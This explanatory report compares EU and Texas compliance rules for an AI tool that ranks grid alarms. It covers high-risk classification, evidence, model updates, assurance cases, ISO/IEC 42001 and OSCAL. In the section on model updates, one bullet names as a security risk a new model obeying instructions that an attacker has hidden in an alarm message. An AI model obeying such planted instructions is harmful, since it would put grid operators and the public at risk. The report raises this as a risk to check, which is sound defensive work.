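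| Essential entity under NIS2 | The company, in Spain | Manage its own and its suppliers' security, report incidents |
| Registered entity under NERC's rules | The company, in Texas | Meet the CIP standards and prove it to auditors |

NERC has no authority over the vendor. If the Texas control room needs something from the vendor, such as notice of a new model, the company has to put that in the contract.

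A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies that system, or adapts another system for a high-risk use, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The company in this example may therefore become the provider if its engineers in Spain let the tool open breakers by itself.

Most duties under the AI Act apply only if the tool is high-risk. If it isn't, the vendor still has to comply with the CRA, and the company with NIS2 and the CIP standards.

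### Is the tool a safety component?

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, derives from them three conditions for a tool like this one to be high-risk. The tool must help to manage or operate the electricity supply, which it does. The vendor must intend it as a safety component. And the company that uses it must be a "critical entity", meaning that a government has designated the company under a separate EU directive because essential services depend on it.

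The vendor may be unable to check the last condition, because the company doesn't have to tell its suppliers whether Spain has designated it. The company may instead demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents, so the vendor may prepare a full high-risk file without ever learning whether the law required one.

A safety component has to protect the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting situations that may lead to physical harm. Tools that only inform people or improve efficiency don't count. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples for electricity, some of which are hard to tell apart. A tool that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it finds them for an operator to check, because it then only gives the operator more information for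 a decision. A tool that warns the control room of a coming outage is also not high-risk, provided that the grid can run safely without it.

The vendor would have a weak argument if it claimed that its tool only advises the operator. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and a provider can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve each action. Selling the ranking and the suggestions as two separate products wouldn't help either, since the Commission would judge linked systems as a whole.

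The Commission's reasoning about the outage warning also doesn't apply to a ranking tool. The Commission argues, correctly, that a false warning causes no outage. But the dangerous mistake for a ranking tool is to put a real emergency in 212th place during a storm, when operators have time for only the top 20. The tool therefore seems to belong in the high-risk category, though nobody can be sure because the guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission accepts in *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading.

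Treating the tool as high-risk is the sensible choice because the vendor can assess it without a notified body, and the CRA requires much of the security work anyway.

In Texas, the company must instead apply the 15-minute test in CIP-002, and the two tests can produce opposite results. The Commission excludes AI that only watches a grid's network for hackers, because it protects against cyberattacks and has no direct safety function. In an important Texas control room, the same software would count as a security monitoring system, which the CIP standards cover.

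### Eight pieces of evidence

The company and the vendor can use much of the same evidence on both continents, but it rarely proves the same thing in both.

| Evidence | What it proves in Europe | What it proves in a CIP audit | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | Which uses the vendor assessed | Little alone, though it supports the CIP-002 rating | What the tool connects to in Texas, and what a failure would do within 15 minutes |
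| Risk file | The vendor looked for foreseeable risks and reduced them | Little, unless the company used it in its supply-chain review under CIP-013 | The company's own assessment of the vendor |
| Test report | One version met the vendor's accuracy thresholds | Nothing about the security checks that CIP-010 requires | Dated tests of the Texas room's security controls |
| Software inventory | Which components the vendor must watch for flaws | Part of the CIP-010 baseline | Open ports and installed patches on the Texas server |
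| Access list | The company controls who can use and oversee the tool | Who had access on a given date | Background checks, training, approvals, removal times and the tool's own accounts |
| Change log | Whether the vendor had planned each change | Whether someone approved each change before installation | The same version numbers in the vendor's log and the company's |
| Operator override log | Operators can overrule the tool, and sometimes do | Very little, since the CIP standards don't cover the quality of advice | The reason for each override |
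| Incident record | What the vendor and the company knew, and when | Whether the company recognised and reported an attack in time | Each regulator's deadline and definition |

The vendor writes the intended-use statement, the risk file, the test report and the software inventory. European law lets the vendor withhold most of these documents unless an authority asks for them, so the company should secure copies through the contract before it pays.

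If the override log shows that operators reject 3% of the tool's suggestions, either the tool is right about 97% of the time or the operators accept nearly everything without thinking. The company can find out which by inserting wrong suggestions into simulator training. Even if operators reject all 20 wrong suggestions, the true rate at which they accept wrong suggestions could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Simulator results also slightly overstate how well operators catch errors, because trainees expect trouble.

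The incident record needs the most extra work, because the regulators define an incident differently. Suppose the tool gives bad advice, the operator follows it and a town loses power. In Spain, this may be a serious incident under the AI Act, but in Texas it isn't a cyber security incident under the CIP standards, because there was no attack. The company may still have to report the Texas outage under other rules.

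If hackers caused the outage in Texas, NERC's standard CIP-008 would give the company one hour to report the attack after determining that it was reportable, while NIS2 would give the Spanish control room 24 hours. Within the United States, one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes. The company should write one factual timeline and copy from it into each report. To test the underlying logs, it can check whether someone could reconstruct the incident from the recorded prompts, actions and changes in privileges, as Ampyx Cyber suggests.

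### The vendor updates the model

Now suppose the vendor replaces the tool's model with a newer one in early 2028, when the EU's high-risk rules apply and the current version of CIP-010 is still in force.

In Europe, most of the questions are for the vendor:

- Did the original file describe this change and the tests for it?
- If it didn't, is the change a substantial modification, so that the vendor must assess the tool again?
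- Does the new model create new security risks, such as obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in an alarm message?

The company's staff in Spain have to check whether the vendor's instructions have changed and whether operators need new training. In Texas, nearly all the questions are for the company:

- Did the file really come from the vendor, and did it arrive unaltered?
- Which security controls could it affect, and do they still work afterwards?
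- Who approved the installation?
- Can the tool now see or do more than before, so that its access approvals and CIP-002 rating need another look?

For a new model, Ampyx Cyber recommends keeping the provider's name, the model's identifier and date, the release notes, the validation results and the decision whether to go back to the old version. The company and the vendor could cover both regimes with six records made on the day.

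| Record | Who signs | Use in Europe | Use in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release record with version, date and digital fingerprint | The vendor's release manager | Updates the technical documentation | Helps show that the file is genuine |
| Decision on whether the change is substantial | The vendor's head of compliance | Determines whether the vendor repeats its assessment | None |
| Accuracy tests for each control room | The vendor's test lead and a senior operator | Shows whether the new version meets the thresholds | No CIP standard requires them |
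| Security review and test results | The company's security engineer | Supports its NIS2 measures | CIP-010 requires the review, and prior testing for high-impact systems |
| Approval to install, with a plan for going back | The manager of each control room | Follows the company's own procedure | CIP-010 requires approval |
| Permissions before and after | The manager who grants access | Supports its NIS2 measures | Shows whether the old approval still fits |

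Most of these signatures are sensible, but no law requires them. But if the vendor has to repeat its assessment, someone with authority to bind it must sign a new EU declaration of conformity. In Texas, NERC requires the company to name a senior manager for the CIP standards, and that manager or a delegate must approve the list of rated systems at least every 15 months. The AI Act doesn't require the deployer in Spain to sign a declaration.

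The Texas room will probably install the update a few weeks later than the Spanish one because of the extra checks. During that time the company will run two versions, so every log entry has to record which version produced it. The vendor can make this easier by sending security fixes separately from new models, which the CRA requires where technically feasible. The Texas room can then install an urgent fix within days and finish its checks on the new model later.

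The European rules also help with model changes that the Texas baseline would miss. As a provider in Europe, the vendor would have to document each change, even if it ran the model on its own computers. The company could require the vendor to send that document to Texas before the change takes effect, at almost no extra cost.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case explains why people should believe that the tool is safe, which records alone don't do. It starts with a claim, breaks it down into smaller claims, backs these with evidence and states the assumptions the argument depends on.

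In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) propose assurance cases for AI because the usual safety standards work badly for it. Those standards contain tables that list the measures to apply at each level of risk, and the tables assume ordinary programming. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail no more than about once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Classification models are typically wrong once in 10 to 1,000 classifications. The AI can't meet the target alone, so engineers have to argue that the system around it makes up the difference.

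For the alarm tool, the argument might run like this. The tool buries one dangerous alarm in 100. An operator who also looks through the full list misses one buried alarm in 10. The protective relay, which doesn't use AI, fails to trip once in 1,000 times. If these failures are independent, all three happen together with probability

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million dangerous alarms. But an operator who has come to trust the ranking may stop reading the full list and miss almost every buried alarm. The risk is then about ten times higher, although no component has got any worse. An assurance case is useful because it forces someone to write "operators read the full list" as an assumption, and an auditor can then go and check it.

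Assurance cases also suit an example with two companies. Adler and Klaes explain that a component's supplier argues that it has certain safety properties, the manufacturer argues that the whole system is safe for its intended use, and the operator argues that the system is safe where it is actually used. These arguments can be combined as modules. The vendor could guarantee a certain ranking accuracy as long as alarms arrive within two seconds. The company would then have to show, separately for Spain and Texas, that alarms arrive within that time.

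The main danger is that people write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in his 2009 review that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, but that the people responsible for preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An assurance case also has no special legal status under either regime, so a vendor still has to follow the AI Act's procedure, and a CIP auditor still goes through the standards one requirement at a time.

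### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate conceals

Suppose the vendor also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages AI. The certificate is good evidence that the vendor has working procedures, and the company can reasonably use it when choosing a supplier. But it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and it does not count as proof of compliance with any CIP standard.

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) looked at what a finding of conformity leaves out. They broke the standard into 159 questions and applied them to the records of Meridian Robotics, an invented company that runs a fleet of mobile robots. For each question, they first decided whether Meridian conformed. They then scored the practice from 0 to 4 on five scales: whether someone could trace it in the records, whether staff carried it out, whether anyone monitored it, whether it improved over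 time, and whether it fitted with the rest of the system.

Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 90%. Surve and colleagues called a practice "high assurance" if it averaged at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and fit. Only 49 of the 143 conforming practices, about a third, reached that level. Under four other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22% to 46%. Meridian scored well for having procedures and using them (2.78 and 2.72 on average) and much worse for monitoring (1.86) and fit (1.65).

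Surve and colleagues invented Meridian's records, so these figures don't describe real companies. One analyst wrote the questions, and nobody has tested whether a second assessor would give the same scores. Meridian also had seven major failures, which a real certifier would normally want corrected before issuing a certificate. But the method shows how the gap can arise. A company can meet a requirement to monitor its AI by holding one review a year, and it would get the same yes-or-no finding as a company that checks every day.

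Meridian had left its communication network outside the scope of its management system, although that network carried the robots' stop commands. A power company relying on a vendor's certificate should therefore check that it covers the team and systems behind the alarm tool. Of the 159 questions, 127 concerned how Meridian was run as an organisation and 32 concerned particular parts of its robots and their operation, so an auditor can spend most of the visit on policies and meetings and very little on the AI.

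### Evidence that software can read

Much compliance evidence consists of documents written months after the work. NIST, the American standards agency, has developed an alternative called OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language), a format for writing security requirements and test results as structured data that software can check. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for the US government, requires it.

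In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (April 2026), Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues extended OSCAL to AI by adding 16 fields, such as what to measure, which threshold to apply, who or what justifies it, and what happens if the system fails. A compliance officer writes the requirements in a file. While the developers train the model, software measures each item, records the result and opens a repair task for every failure. The software also stores fingerprints of the data and the model, and a list of the software components.

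They tried this on a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 German loan records.

| Check | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the rarer outcome to the commoner one | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Ratio between men and women | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio between age groups | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy | 0.795 | 0.70 | Pass |
| Gap between men and women in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

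The software detected the age problem and opened a repair task. On its strictest setting, it would have stopped the training. The developers adjusted the model for sex but not for age, so the task was still open at the end.

Two of the passes are much less convincing. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also report rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which give a ratio of 0.787 and would fail the check. They don't explain the difference. The rates also match the shares of women and men in the dataset whose credit was bad (109 of 310 and 191 of 690), so the software seems to have compared the wrong outcome. For good credit, the ratio would be about 0.90. The accuracy threshold is unconvincing because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good risks, so a program that approved everybody would be right 70% of the time and meet the threshold.

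All of these results were in valid OSCAL. The format lets a regulator's computer confirm that a check took place, when it took place and what threshold it used, but a person still has to judge whether the check made sense.

The other trial used an existing model that outlines 105 structures in whole-body CT scans. The same software worked without changes to the model's code and produced 37 results, broken down by patients' age and sex. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't report the scores, so the trial shows only that the format can hold this kind of evidence. They haven't tried it on language models, and it doesn't cover a company's quality system or what happens after sale. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software, though anyone can inspect the code.

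OSCAL would be of modest use for the alarm tool, even at best. The vendor could generate the component list and the fingerprint once, and the company could load them into its records in both countries. In Texas, the company could automatically compare the fingerprint with that of the installed file. But no regulator in the example has agreed to accept OSCAL for AI, so the company would still have to produce ordinary reports for its auditors.

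### What cannot be reused

Legal conclusions don't transfer between the two regimes. The vendor's declaration that the tool conforms to the AI Act has no force in Texas, and a clean CIP audit proves nothing about compliance with Articles 9 to 15. Software won't catch a legal mistake either. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues classify their CT system under Annex III of the AI Act, although medical devices are high-risk through device law. Their results still passed the format check.

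Roles don't transfer between the regimes because each holds a different party responsible. In Spain, the vendor is responsible for errors in its test report, while in Texas the company is responsible for its own compliance even if the vendor misled it.

The company can't use an access list from the day of the European assessment to show a CIP auditor who had access 14 months later. It can't recreate the missing lists afterwards, so it has to start keeping them on the day it installs the tool.

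The least obvious problem is which emergencies each figure is based on. Suppose the vendor tests the new model on 400 past emergencies, 360 from Spain and 40 from Texas, and requires it to rank the key alarm near the top in at least 95% of them. The model fails in 12 cases, or 3%, so it passes. But if four of the failures were in Spain and eight in Texas, it failed in about 1% of the Spanish emergencies and 20% of the Texan ones. The vendor's European file would correctly record a pass, while the Texas control room would be using a tool that falls well short of the 95% requirement there.

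### Do trade agreements help?

The EU has agreements with the United States and Canada under which each side accepts some of the other's conformity assessments. An approved laboratory on one side can test products against the other side's rules, so an American laboratory can check a radio against European requirements before the maker ships it. The agreements mostly do not make the rules themselves equivalent.

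The agreement between the EU and the United States dates from 1998. Its parts on telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference and medicines work in practice. Under the medicines part, regulators rely on each other's factory inspections. The parts on electrical safety and medical devices never came into full operation. A separate agreement covers equipment for ships. In August 2025 the two sides said they would make conformity assessment easier in additional industrial sectors.

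In 2017, a protocol to CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, replaced an older deal. The protocol covers a longer list of products, including electrical and radio equipment, toys, machinery and measuring instruments. Medical devices are listed as candidates for later inclusion.

Neither agreement has a section on AI. An approved body might examine AI as part of a listed product, such as a machine, but only as far as the rules for that product require. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, bodies in another country could do the work of notified bodies if the EU concludes a suitable agreement with that country.

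Even a new agreement would not help the alarm tool, because these agreements cover the results of outside assessors, and the vendor does its own assessment of this tool. A CIP audit doesn't assess a product. An agreement in the other direction would also need North American rules to test against, and few resemble the AI Act. Canada's federal AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in early 2025. At state level, the United States has too many rules. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a collection of more than 200 federal and state laws and regulations on AI, and another of over 1,400 AI-related standards from around the world.

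The audit that five countries share for medical devices would be a better model for the power company. NERC and the Spanish authorities could agree on a common set of records for control-room software and let one auditor examine them, while each still decided for itself whether the company complied. They wouldn't need a trade agreement, but they would have to agree on what counts as an incident.
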